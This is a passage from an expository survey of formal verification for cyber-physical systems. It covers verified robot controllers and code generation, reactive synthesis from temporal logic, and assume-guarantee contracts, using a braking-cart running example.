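The chain uses three proof assistants, so Bohrer and colleagues had to ensure that a proof in one stayed valid in the next. They export proofs from KeYmaera X, which can have about 200,000 steps, and recheck them with a program that they verified separately. For the corridor robot, this takes 6.5 seconds. The guarantee still assumes that the arithmetic software, some definitions translated by hand between proof assistants, and the sensor and motor drivers are correct. It also requires that the unproved controller cannot overwrite the checking program's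 memory.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small Raspberry Pi robot. Its top speed is 25 centimetres per second, and each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor's driver was written in Python. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One controller drove at a chosen speed and stopped when it should. A deliberately faulty one sped up to the maximum near the obstacle. The checks detected this, took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and stopped the robot at about 2.6 centimetres. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved toward it, and followed the obstacle when it moved away.

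This is good evidence that the checks run fast enough on cheap hardware and don't stop the robot needlessly. It is weaker evidence about safety, partly because the theorem assumes sensor readings are exact. The robot's sensor could be wrong by 3 centimetres and detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. The experiment used a safety margin of about 3 centimetres to cover the measurement error, which interval arithmetic could in principle represent. Neither the margin nor the intervals would help if the sensor missed the obstacle. The team later extended the approach to robots that follow a series of waypoints, according to their project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*.

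### Code that is approximately equivalent to its model

VeriPhy preserves a model's safety but not the rest of its behaviour. In *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes (Full Version)*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) aim for code that does nearly everything the model does.

The models consist of parallel processes that exchange messages over channels. One process might represent the vehicle's motion while another computes commands. A process can evolve according to a differential equation until a condition becomes false or a message interrupts it. Sending and receiving happen at the same time, so whichever process is ready first waits for the other.

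C has no differential equations or channels of this kind. The generator replaces continuous motion with small time steps of length *h*, using the Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical technique. It turns each process into a thread, a part of a program that runs alongside others, and uses locks to coordinate the messages. One exchange in the model becomes several operations in C, and in the proof, the exchange happens when the receiver copies the value.

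The C program can't match the model exactly because its steps only approximate the model's motion. Wang and colleagues therefore prove an approximate bisimulation, with tolerances *h* for time and δ (delta) for values. Each state of the model corresponds to a state of the C program whose values differ by at most δ. Whenever the model or the program takes a step, the other can take a matching step whose timing differs by less than *h*, and the resulting states also correspond.

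This can fail if the model makes a decision when a value is very close to a boundary. Suppose a vehicle brakes when its speed exceeds 10 metres per second. If the speed is 10.001 in the model but 9.999 in the program, only the model's vehicle brakes, and the two may soon be far apart. The theorem therefore applies only to "robustly safe" models, in which the values are never that close to a boundary when the program makes a decision. When continuous motion crosses a boundary that should end it, the values must also move well past the boundary within a short time. Wang and colleagues describe working out suitable tolerances as very challenging.

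The theorem also covers only a fixed length of time *T*, because small errors can grow. Leaving aside a possible shorter step at the end, the error in the motion is at most

exp(*LT*) · *s* + *C* · *h*⁴ · (exp(*LT*) − 1)/*L*,

where *s* is the error at the start, *L* limits how quickly nearby motions can separate, and *C* is a constant that depends on the equations. Halving the step *h* makes the second term 16 times smaller but does nothing to the first. If *LT* is 10, the bound allows a starting error to grow about 22,000-fold. This is a worst case, and actual errors are often far smaller. But for safety the tolerance matters: if the program may differ from the model by δ, the model has to keep the cart more than δ away from the obstacle.

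Wang and colleagues tried the generator on a cruise-control system with separate processes for detecting obstacles, controlling speed and reading the driver's buttons. In their scenario, the driver sets a speed of 3 metres per second, a slower obstacle appears ahead for ten seconds, and the driver later reduces the speed. The vehicle's speed in the generated program differed from a simulation of the model by 0.138% on average. The program was 3,500 to 4,000 lines long, compared with about 2,500 from an earlier generator that had no such proof, and it ran somewhat less efficiently. The two programs behaved almost identically, so for this scenario the proof increased confidence in the code but did not improve the driving. The experiment compared only software and did not involve an actual car.

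The generator is the last stage of Mars, the toolchain that Zhan and colleagues describe. Engineers draw the physics and control in Simulink and describe the processors, threads and communication links in AADL, a language for system architecture. Mars translates both into communicating processes, which engineers can simulate or verify before generating C. In another cruise-control example, with six modes of operation, an automatic solver confirmed all 1,288 conditions needed to prove that the speed stays within its limits.

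### Rounding, timing and multicore processors

The error bound of Wang and colleagues covers the error from replacing continuous motion with steps, but not floating-point rounding. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) presents a program that checks claimed limits on rounding error, with a proof that the checker is correct. Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026), in *HELIX*, account for rounding within a compiler. They translate a formula over the real numbers through five intermediate languages into LLVM code that uses floating point. For their example, a robot safety monitor, they prove a limit on how far the floating-point result can be from the exact real-number result. That analysis is specific to the monitor, so a different program would need its own. They leave the final translation into machine code to other projects.

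Timing is a bigger gap, because CompCert's theorem covers the order of a program's interactions but not how long they take. Code that brakes a second too late can still count as correctly compiled. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, time is a variable that the program itself advances, and the theorem doesn't show that a real processor will keep up with it. VeriPhy measures the actual delay but can only report a missed deadline afterwards. Lustre programs do a bounded amount of work per step, but converting that bound to milliseconds requires a detailed model of the processor.

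Such a model is much harder to build for multicore processors, which run several programs at once. The cores usually share memory and the connections to it, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another even if they exchange no data. The cruise-control system in Mars avoids this problem by running every thread on a single processor.

Researchers have closed most of these gaps separately, and VeriPhy closes several of them together for a slow robot with one control loop. But nobody can yet reliably turn a proved model of a complex machine into multicore code with a single proof that covers the approximation of motion, the rounding and the deadlines.

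## Can a controller be computed directly from its specification?

A person worked out the cart's rule for accelerating, and a proof then confirmed it. In reactive synthesis, a program instead computes the controller from the specification. The controller satisfies the specification for every environment behaviour that the specification allows. If no such controller exists, the program reports that.

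The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957. A circuit receives an endless stream of inputs and produces an endless stream of outputs, and each output can depend only on the inputs received so far. Church asked for a method that takes a logical formula relating the two streams and constructs a circuit that satisfies it for every possible input stream. According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber found such a method in 1969, but the computation it required grew so quickly with the length of the formula that Larry Stockmeyer called the search for an efficient version "foredoomed".

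The prospects improved after Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G *p* means that *p* holds at every step from now on, F *p* that it holds now or at some later step, and X *p* that it holds at the next step. So G(*request* → F *grant*) means that every request eventually receives a grant. GF *p* means that at every step, *p* holds then or later, so *p* holds infinitely often.

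### Two carts and one crossing

Finkbeiner's main example is an arbiter, which shares one resource between two clients. Suppose the clients are two carts that need the same crossing. Cart 1 asks to cross with the signal *r*₁, and the arbiter lets it cross during the current step with *g*₁. Cart 2 has *r*₂ and *g*₂. The specification is:

```
G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)
G (r1 → F g1)
G (r2 → F g2)
```

The carts must never cross together (¬ means "not"), and each request must eventually succeed.

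Synthesis treats this as a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round the environment chooses which requests to send, and the controller then chooses the grants. The controller wins if the resulting sequence satisfies all three formulas. A winning strategy chooses grants so that the controller wins whatever the environment does. A specification is realisable if a winning strategy exists, and the tool then returns one as the controller.

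The arbiter needs to remember only which carts are still waiting, so the game has four positions: nobody is waiting, cart 1 is, cart 2 is, or both are. The controller wins by serving any cart left over from an earlier round, and favouring cart 1 only if nobody was waiting and both ask at once. If both ask in the first round, cart 1 crosses and cart 2 waits. Cart 2 crosses in the second round even if cart 1 asks again. No cart ever waits more than one round. If the controller always favoured cart 1, it would lose, because the environment could send a request from cart 1 in every round and keep cart 2 waiting forever.

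Finkbeiner points out that an even simpler controller satisfies the specification. It ignores the requests and gives grants to the clients alternately. The specification allows this because none of its formulas forbids a grant that nobody requested. An engineer who wants to rule out such grants has to add another formula.

### Specifications that no controller can meet

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, give the example G(*r* ↔ X *g*), where ↔ means "exactly when". The controller must issue a grant exactly one step after each request, which it can do by remembering whether a request has just arrived. Now suppose that a cart has to brake exactly when an obstacle will appear at the next step:

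G(*brake* ↔ X *obstacle*).

Many sequences satisfy this formula, so it isn't contradictory, but the controller has to choose before the environment does. If the cart brakes, the environment can leave the track clear, and if the cart doesn't, the environment can put an obstacle there. The specification is unrealisable because meeting it would require knowing the future. In such cases, the synthesis tool SemML can return the environment's winning strategy, which helps the engineer see what went wrong.

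A specification may also be unrealisable because it lacks an assumption about the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an example in which every request needs a grant but a cancel signal blocks grants. No controller can guarantee this, because the environment can cancel forever. It is enough to assume that after a request, the cancelling eventually stops if there has been no grant yet. Assuming that the environment never cancels would also work, but is much stronger than necessary. The paper presents an algorithm for computing assumptions of the weaker kind.

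### The cost of full temporal logic

In the worst case, the time needed for synthesis from LTL grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. To set up the game, a tool usually translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the sequence step by step and checks whether it satisfies the formula. This automaton can need exponentially many states, and it may allow several next states for the same step. The game needs exactly one position after each round, and removing the ambiguity can increase the number of states exponentially again. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ equals 65,536 when *n* is 4 and about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that no algorithm can avoid this growth for every formula.

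They also found that the problem becomes undecidable when two or more controllers each see only their own inputs. Researchers have solved special cases, but the general result is discouraging for connected vehicles. Ozay (2013), in *Control for Composition*, called for scalable ways to synthesise decentralised controllers for vehicles that keep moving in and out of communication range.

### GR(1), a cheaper fragment

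Many practical specifications don't need all of LTL. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, describe a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". Its central formula is

(GF *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *p*ₘ) → (GF *q*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *q*ₙ).

If every *p* keeps recurring, every *q* must too. The *p*s are assumptions about the environment, and the *q*s are the controller's guarantees. The specification can also state how the game starts and restrict each side's moves with rules like "never grant both". The arbiter fits this form, with "cart 1 is not waiting" as *q*₁ and "cart 2 is not waiting" as *q*₂.

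The algorithm works backwards from the goals. With a single goal *q*, it marks every position where *q* holds, then every position from which the controller can force the game into a marked position in one round, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The controller can reach *q* at least once from every marked position. To reach *q* infinitely often, the controller must also be able to return to it, so the algorithm discards any goal position from which the controller can't return and starts marking again. With several goals, the controller must be able to get from each one to the next, in a cycle. The algorithm also accepts positions where the controller can keep some *p* false forever, because the implication then holds whatever happens to the *q*s. These nested computations are called fixed points because each one stops when another pass changes nothing.

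For the arbiter, the controller can clear either cart from any position by granting that cart's request. The algorithm therefore marks every position. Under the resulting strategy, the controller aims for *q*₁, then *q*₂, then *q*₁ again.

Each step handles a whole set of positions at once, and the number of steps grows in proportion to *mnN*², where *N* is the number of positions. This growth is far slower than doubly exponential, but each added Boolean (true-or-false) variable still doubles *N*.

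Bloem and colleagues tested the method on an arbiter for a real bus designed by the chip company Arm. Synthesis took a few seconds when two devices could request the bus, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The generated circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten arbiter, whose size barely changes with the number of devices. *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (2010) reports that a more compact specification of the same arbiter reduced both synthesis time and circuit size by an order of magnitude.

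### A forklift made of Lego

Researchers have also used GR(1) to synthesise controllers for physical machines, including cars that look for a parking space. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes in detail a small robot that carries cargo between stations. The specification has 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees, including one that the robot stops when someone presses the emergency button. It uses 23 Boolean variables, which have about 8 million possible combinations of values. An ordinary laptop took 0.2 seconds to establish that the specification was realisable and another 1.8 seconds to build a controller with 3,412 states.

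Synthesis was this fast partly because the specification contains very little physics. The distance sensors report only "clear" or "blocked", turning is a single command, and assumptions describe what the commands achieve. An early version of the specification assumed that the way ahead would be clear after a turn. That assumption failed in a corner of the room, where the robot turned, faced another wall and stopped.

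In that version the robot paused for two seconds after each command. A later version without the pause was more sensitive to bad sensor readings. Its specification assumed that the robot would meet at most two obstacles between stations, but readings near the sensor's threshold flickered between "clear" and "blocked" and violated this assumption. The robot then drove forward endlessly and no longer stopped at obstacles. This did not violate the specification, which constrains the controller only as long as the assumptions about the environment hold.

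### Winning by breaking the assumptions

A controller can also make an assumption false. The specification for an early forklift controller assumed that driving forward would eventually take the robot out of a station, and that the station sensor's reading would not change while the robot stood still. The controller drove forward and, if the robot was still in the station at the next step, stopped and never moved again. The robot could then never leave the station, so the first assumption was false and the controller had no further obligations.

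In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) found the same behaviour in a six-cell maze. Two robots each have to keep visiting two corners, and a single passage in the middle connects the upper and lower halves. A GR(1) tool computed a strategy for the first robot on the assumption that the second keeps reaching its corners. The first robot stops permanently in the passage or in one of the second robot's corners. Neither robot then keeps visiting both its corners, but the controller still satisfies its specification.

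*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) argues that this notion of correctness is too weak. It proposes that controllers should also help the environment meet its assumptions where possible, and keep trying to meet their guarantees after an assumption fails. GR(1) tools already prevent a controller from breaking its own safety rules before the environment has broken one, so a cart can't hit an obstacle just because some assumption will fail later. This doesn't help with recurring goals like those in the maze.

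One remedy is to accept only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the controller does, which a tool can check by swapping the two players' roles. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) includes a condition of this kind in its definition of an assumption. But in the maze, this condition would exclude a sensible assumption, because the controlled robot could park and keep the other robot from reaching its corners. Without the assumption, no strategy works, since the other robot might park instead.

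Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and restrict the controller instead. The controller must always leave the environment able to meet its recurring assumptions. Their algorithm produces a robot that waits for the other to pass and then crosses. The algorithm needs four nested fixed points instead of three, but its worst-case running time grows at the same rate.

This wouldn't have helped with the flickering sensor, because the controller did not cause that violation. Some methods produce controllers that tolerate up to a fixed number of violations, provided the periods between them are long enough to recover. Bloem and colleagues point out that this only extends the set of behaviours the controller can handle, and that there is no guarantee outside that set. *INPROVF* (2025) instead uses language models to repair a robot's controller after a violation.

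### Dividing the physical world into cells

The forklift's designers simplified the physics by hand, so the guarantee holds only if they did it correctly. A tool can instead derive the simplification from the equations of motion. It divides the range of each physical variable into cells and records, for each cell and each command, every cell the plant might be in when the next command arrives. This record is a finite abstraction of the plant. In the game, the environment chooses which of the possible cells comes next. A strategy that wins against every choice also works on the modelled plant, because the plant's motion is always among the recorded possibilities.

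Suppose the cart's position cells are 1 metre wide and its speed cells are 0.1 metres per second wide, with a separate cell for a cart at rest. Commands arrive every 0.1 seconds. The cart is between 50 and 51 metres along the track, moving at between 5.0 and 5.1 m/s, and it accelerates at 2 m/s². When the next command arrives, the cart is between 50.51 and 51.52 metres along the track, so the tool records two possible position cells.

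The abstraction doesn't record where the cart is within its cell, and the resulting errors add up. If the same cart brakes at 5 m/s², it stops within about 2.6 metres. But braking can take eleven steps, and at each step the abstraction allows the cart to cross into the next position cell. The tool must therefore allow for 11 metres of travel, and it may report that no safe controller exists even when one does.

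Smaller cells reduce this error, but more of them are needed. With 100 cells for each variable, the cart's position and speed give 10,000 combinations. A drone has three position variables and three velocity variables, which give 10¹². Storing one byte for each would take a terabyte, not counting the moves between them. If the drone's three angles and three rates of rotation also matter, the number rises to 10²⁴.

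*Formal Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Belta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2017) confirms that the size of these abstractions grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Researchers have nevertheless built abstractions of road networks with almost 60 variables by using the fact that most variables in traffic models do not affect each other directly. For simple robots, engineers often treat the problem as planning on a grid and leave the detailed motion to other software. But Belta and colleagues note that the continuous motion itself is important for tasks such as grasping or walking on two legs.

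### Proposing and checking

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis avoids solving the whole game at once. A proposer suggests a controller, and a checker looks for a behaviour that violates the specification. If it finds one, the proposer has to find a controller that handles it and all earlier counterexamples. The process ends when the checker proves that no violation exists. The proposer can use any method, including guesswork, because only the checker has to be trusted.

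In this example, the cart has the same acceleration, braking and delay as before. It may accelerate only at speeds up to 10 m/s, and only if at least *d* metres remain, where *d* is a whole number the proposer must find. The proposer tries 5. The checker finds a counterexample in which the cart is moving at 10 m/s with 11 metres left. The cart can still stop, but it would need 11.414 metres to accelerate safely. This rules out every value up to 11. The proposer then tries 12, and the checker proves it safe.

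The search was short because the proposer was limited to very simple rules, and the rule it found is too cautious. A cart that stops 11 metres from the obstacle can never move again, although at walking pace it would need less than half a metre to stop. Allowing rules that depend on speed would fix this but would make the search larger.

Katis, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Towards Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts involving Infinite Theories*, compute components from contracts that involve numbers as well as Boolean signals. They call a state viable if, for every input the contract's assumption allows, some next state satisfies the guarantee and is also viable. The contract is realisable if at least one permitted starting state is viable. In one example, a component's output depends on how two integer inputs compare, and the contract assumes that the inputs are never equal. Without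 that assumption, the contract is unrealisable because equal inputs would require contradictory outputs.

The tool built by Katis and colleagues tries to prove that a valid response always exists, given the last few steps, and then turns the proof into a program of nested if-then-else statements. They used it to produce the mode controller of a simple microwave oven from one assumption and nine guarantees, such as that the oven cooks only when the door is closed. At that time the synthesis step handled only integers, and they left real numbers to future work. They also warned that some of the programs might need unlimited precision. CESAR, the tool that fills in the train's control rules, works with real numbers. Other recent tools combine temporal logic with numbers by calling an ordinary LTL synthesiser repeatedly and refining the problem after each counterexample.

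### The annual competition

*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of a contest in which synthesis tools have competed every year since 2014. A tool has one hour for each specification. In some tracks it only has to determine whether the specification is realisable. In others it must also produce a circuit, which the organisers check with a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour of the circuit and returns either a proof that it is correct or a counterexample. The main ranking counts correct solutions. In another, circuits with fewer logic gates score higher. The specifications come from participants' research and published papers, and the organisers generate harder versions, for example by increasing a parameter such as the number of clients.

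The 2025 LTL set contained 1,586 specifications. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that the winning tool, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and SemML solved 1,295. The paper's own method, which uses language models to propose solutions, solved more than either. SemML builds only part of the automaton and uses machine learning to guess which parts will decide the game. Křetínský and colleagues report that SemML 2.0 solves significantly more of the same set than the earlier tools, and faster.

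These results are about Boolean signals. Many of the benchmarks describe hardware components, and one is an endless version of tic-tac-toe. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a tool could control a physical system. Belta and colleagues noted in 2017 that synthesis for cyber-physical systems had no agreed set of benchmarks.

### Complete specifications and realistic physics

Engineers who verify an existing controller can check only a few critical properties. For synthesis, they have to write down everything that matters, because the tool may return any controller that satisfies the formulas. They even have to include facts too obvious for a person to mention, such as *INPROVF*'s example that an object cannot be in two places at once. Software can generate some of these facts automatically, but not the purpose of the task.

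Writing the formulas was difficult even for the bus arbiter, which had a published standard. Arm's document left many points open, and its helpdesk found errors in an early version of the specification. Synthesis helped expose mistakes, which usually made the specification unrealisable or produced obviously wrong results, but finding the cause was hard. For one unrealisable version of the forklift's specification, the environment's winning strategy had 3,735 states, and Maoz and Ringert had to step through it by hand. They also couldn't express a reasonable assumption about picking up cargo in GR(1), so they weakened the guarantee instead.

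Belta and colleagues consider poorly articulated specifications a particular problem for cyber-physical systems, where the environment includes people, weather and worn parts. Synthesising a controller for a delivery drone would take two steps that nobody can yet do reliably. Engineers would have to state everything that matters about the drone's task and surroundings, and a tool would then have to solve a game over a dozen or more interacting continuous variables.

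## When do verified parts make a verified whole?

A delivery drone is too large a system to verify all at once, but engineers can verify its components separately and use contracts to combine the results. The combined proof holds only if the components and their surroundings together satisfy every assumption in the separate proofs.

### Three contracts for the cart

Suppose the cart travels at a constant 10 m/s until it brakes. Its sensor continuously reports the distance to the obstacle, with an error of up to 0.5 metres. Each report is 0.05 seconds old when it arrives, and the cart moves 0.5 metres in that time. The true distance *d* may therefore be up to 1 metre less than the reported distance *r*. The controller reacts instantly, but the brakes start to act 0.1 seconds after a command, when the cart has covered another metre. They then slow the cart at 5 m/s², and it stops after another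 10 metres.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The cart moves at no more than 10 m/s | *d* ≥ *r* − 1 |
| Brake | The cart moves at no more than 10 m/s | The cart stops within 11 metres of the command |
| Controller | *d* ≥ *r* − 1, and the cart stops within 11 metres of the command | The cart does not pass the obstacle |

The controller can meet its contract by braking when *r* falls to 12 metres, which leaves 11 metres for stopping and 1 for the sensor. In the worst case the cart stops just as it reaches the obstacle, so a real design would add a margin.

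Suppose someone replaces the sensor with one that is equally accurate but has a delay of 0.15 seconds. The cart moves 1.5 metres in that time, so the new sensor guarantees only *d* ≥ *r* − 2. The controller's assumption is now wrong by up to 1 metre. When the sensor reports 12 metres, the obstacle may be only 10 metres away, and the cart needs 11 to stop. It would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. To stop in time, the controller would have to brake when the sensor reports 13 metres.

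*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) uses contracts to work out which component is responsible for such a failure. A contract is active if its assumptions and guarantees both hold, failed if the assumptions hold but a guarantee does not, and idle if an assumption does not hold. After the swap, the controller's contract is idle, so the crash is not the controller's fault. The new sensor fails the old sensor's contract, even though it meets the specifications in its own data sheet.

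### The algebra of contracts

To combine contracts by calculation, engineers need a more exact definition. A behaviour is a complete record of how every variable changes over time. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of behaviours. *A* contains the behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component needs, and *G* contains those in which the component does what it should. If *M* is the set of behaviours that a component can produce, the component meets the contract when

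*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

In *A Platform-Based Design Methodology with Contracts and Related Tools*, Nuzzo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues describe an amplifier whose contract requires it to double any input between −1 and 1. The amplifier still meets this contract if its output stays at 2 for all larger inputs, because the contract requires nothing outside that range.

Since a contract requires nothing when its assumption fails, an engineer can extend *G* with every behaviour outside *A* without changing which components meet the contract. The result, called a saturated contract, simplifies the formulas.

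One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For saturated contracts, (*A*₁, *G*₁) refines (*A*₂, *G*₂) when

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ and *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂.

A component that meets the refined contract can replace one that meets the original. A sensor with an error of 0.3 metres and the old delay would be a safe replacement in the cart. The sensor with the longer delay was not, because its contract does not refine the old one.

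Composition gives the contract of two connected components. For saturated contracts the formulas are

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂),

where ∪ means "in either set" and ¬ means "everything outside". The first formula requires both guarantees to hold. The second might be expected to require both assumptions too, but it also includes every behaviour in which a component breaks its guarantee. Correct components never produce those behaviours, so the surroundings don't have to prevent them.

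This extra term allows one component's guarantee to satisfy another's assumption. In an example by Nuzzo and colleagues, a producer guarantees that a number *y* is positive, and a consumer assumes it. The combined assumption is "*y* is positive or *y* is not positive", which is always true, so the pair assumes nothing about its surroundings.

Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, checked these definitions in the proof assistant Coq. They proved that if two components meet their contracts, the combination meets the composed contract. They also proved that each component's own assumption holds in any surroundings the composed contract allows. No contract that strictly refines the composed one has both properties for all such components. These theorems cover components that share the same variables, and they proved only part of what they wanted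 for components with different variables.

Composition can also produce a contract that no component could meet. Nuzzo and colleagues describe one that requires the output to equal 2*u* and exceed 3 for any input *u* between −1 and 1. Kastenbaum and colleagues note that their composition operator doesn't rule out such contracts, so engineers have to check for them separately. Contracts of this form also can't express security properties that compare several runs of a system.

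### The contract of a missing part

Engineers often know what the whole machine must do and have already chosen some of its parts. The quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part. A component completes the system if and only if its contract refines the quotient.

Suppose the cart's brake and controller are fixed, and the controller brakes at a reported distance of 12 metres. The missing sensor must then guarantee *d* ≥ *r* − 1. At 10 m/s, its error in metres plus ten times its delay in seconds can be at most 1. A sensor with a delay of 0.08 seconds could have an error of up to 0.2 metres, but one with a delay of 0.15 seconds would fail even if it had no measurement error.

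*Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) presents quotients as a way to find the contracts of missing subsystems early in a project. Researchers have also begun to use quotients to delegate work to AI agents.

### Components that depend on each other

Contracts can also depend on each other in a loop. The sensor in the first section was guaranteed to be accurate only if hard braking didn't shake it. Suppose the controller now guarantees not to brake too hard, provided the sensor is accurate. Each component then assumes what the other guarantees, so it would be circular to conclude from the two contracts that both guarantees hold. An inaccurate reading could cause hard braking at the same moment as the hard braking causes the inaccurate reading. Neither component would have broken its contract, because both assumptions would be false.

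The composition formula avoids this mistake. Since both guarantees permit a joint failure, the composed contract assumes that the surroundings prevent it. But the surroundings control neither the braking nor the reading, so the contracts are incompatible.

Some loops are harmless. For example, Nuzzo and colleagues connect a component that squares its input to a diode that assumes its input is not negative. The square of a number is never negative, so the diode's assumption holds whatever the diode does.

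When both components do need something from each other, separating their obligations in time can solve the problem. Suppose the software runs in steps and the contracts are now as follows:

- The sensor is accurate at each step if the cart has not braked too hard at any earlier step.
- The controller does not brake too hard at any step if the sensor has been accurate at every earlier step.

The proof is by induction. If either component ever failed, there would be a first step at which one did. Both would have behaved correctly until then, so both contracts would still require correct behaviour at that step. Neither component can therefore be the first to fail, so neither ever fails. The proof still works if the controller depends on the current reading, as long as the sensor depends only on earlier braking.

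This argument fails for liveness. Suppose two carts meet at a crossing, and each guarantees that it will eventually cross, provided that the other eventually does. If both wait forever, both assumptions are false, so both carts meet their contracts. Induction doesn't help because a waiting cart could always cross later, so there is no first step at which it fails. One remedy is to require one of the carts to cross without waiting for the other.

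### Proving a parent contract with AGREE

AGREE checks contracts in system models written in AADL, the architecture language that Mars also uses. Incer, Badithela and colleagues note in *Pacti* (2023) that AGREE verifies a system level by level, using a temporal logic that refers to the past. A contract in AGREE means that at every step, the guarantee holds if the assumption has held up to and including that step.

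To prove a parent component's contract from those of its children, AGREE checks two kinds of claim:

- Each child's assumption holds at the current step if the parent's assumption has held so far and every child's guarantee held at all earlier steps.
- The parent's guarantee holds at the current step if the parent's assumption and all the children's guarantees have held so far.

A child may also depend on another child's guarantee at the current step, as long as these dependencies don't form a loop. All the guarantees then hold at every step, by induction. A contract of this form can express only safety properties, so the problem of the two waiting carts doesn't arise.

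A model checker tries to prove the claims or find a counterexample. For the cart with the slower sensor, a counterexample would be a run in which the sensor reports 12 metres when the obstacle is 10 metres away. An engineer can then see that the sensor's guarantee is too weak for the controller.

Each child can have children of its own. The brake might consist of a valve, a pump and a small program, and AGREE can prove the brake's contract from theirs. The proof about the cart uses only the brake's contract, so it still holds if a supplier redesigns the pump, as long as the brake still meets its contract. At the lowest level, someone has to show by other means that the actual software and hardware meet their contracts. Engineers have used AGREE on an unmanned helicopter.

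### Safety in one layer, progress in two

Liveness needs a different argument, especially when components work at different speeds. Their contracts may describe the same quantity in different ways. Nuzzo and colleagues consider a contract that requires an electrical load to have power within three time steps, and another that describes the load's voltage as a smooth curve rising toward a final value. To compare them, an engineer has to define "has power". If it means reaching two thirds of the final voltage, the second contract refines the first only if the curve's time constant, which measures how slowly the voltage rises, is less than about 2.7 steps.

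In *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026) study a common arrangement in which a slow planner chooses a new target at regular intervals and a fast controller continuously moves the physical system toward it. The system must stay within safe limits, get close to a goal and remain there.

The fast layer ensures safety by itself. A program called a reference governor moves the target gradually toward the one the planner requested, and stops whenever going further might take the system out of its safe region. The system stays safe whatever the planner requests, as long as outside disturbances stay within their assumed limits.

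Reaching the goal requires both layers. The planner uses a simplified model and assumes the real system ends each interval close to the model's prediction. The controller can make this true only if the target doesn't change too much at once and there is enough time to reach it. So the contract limits how far the target may move and requires each interval to be at least as long as the controller needs to settle.

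The layers depend on each other, but not at the same moment. The planner chooses its target from a measurement at the start of an interval, and the controller follows that target until the interval ends. Takayama and colleagues can therefore use induction over the intervals to show that the planner's assumption always holds. Unlike the waiting carts, the planner must also ensure that its plan makes progress toward the goal. If it can't find a plan, it repeats the previous target, and the system remains safe but may stop making progress.

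They tested the design in a simulation of a battery and a supercapacitor, which stores less energy than the battery but responds faster. The supercapacitor kept the voltage between 380 and 420 volts, while the battery reached its target charge. The required interval was longer than necessary in this example because the controller could largely compensate for known changes in demand.

### Computing contracts with Pacti

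With AGREE, an engineer writes the parent's contract and the tool checks it. Pacti, an open-source tool by Incer and colleagues, can compute the whole system's contract from those of its parts. It looks for a contract that mentions only the system's own inputs and outputs, which is shorter than the one the composition formula gives directly. The formula's result is correct, but it includes all the system's internal variables and gets longer with every component.

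In one Pacti example, a component assumes that its input satisfies *i* ≤ 2 and guarantees that its output satisfies *o* ≤ *i*. A second component takes *o* as its input, assumes *o* ≤ 1, and guarantees that its output satisfies *p* ≤ *o*. Pacti has to remove *o* from the combined contract. Since *o* is never more than *i*, it is enough for the combined component to assume *i* ≤ 1, which makes the original limit of 2 redundant. The combined component guarantees *p* ≤ *i*, which follows from the two original guarantees.

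This contract is slightly weaker than the exact one. If *i* were 2 and the first component happened to produce 0.5, the system would still work, but the computed assumption excludes that case. The contract is still reliable, because any system built from correct parts meets it.

The original version of Pacti handled only linear inequalities. The cart's contracts can be written that way because its speed before braking is fixed. If the speed varied, the *v*² in the braking distance would need a linear approximation, as it does in SpaceEx. Pacti also can't combine two components when each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs, so it couldn't handle the loop between the sensor and the controller. Graebener and colleagues point out that the result can also depend on the order in which an engineer combines the components, because Pacti removes internal variables after each step.

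Incer and colleagues used Pacti's quotient to derive a requirement for the vision system of a self-driving car near a pedestrian crossing. The whole car had to respond correctly to a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*), where *d* is the distance to the crossing, between 1 and 10. The controller's contract guaranteed a probability of at least 1.58*p* − 0.622, where *p* is the share of pedestrians that the vision system recognises. Pacti calculated that *p* must be at least 1.02 − 0.063*d*, and never less than 0.6. The vision system must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 70% at 5.

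The vision system's developers could test it against those figures without knowing how the controller works. But a success rate measured on test images applies to the road only if the images are representative of road conditions, and no calculation with contracts can establish that.

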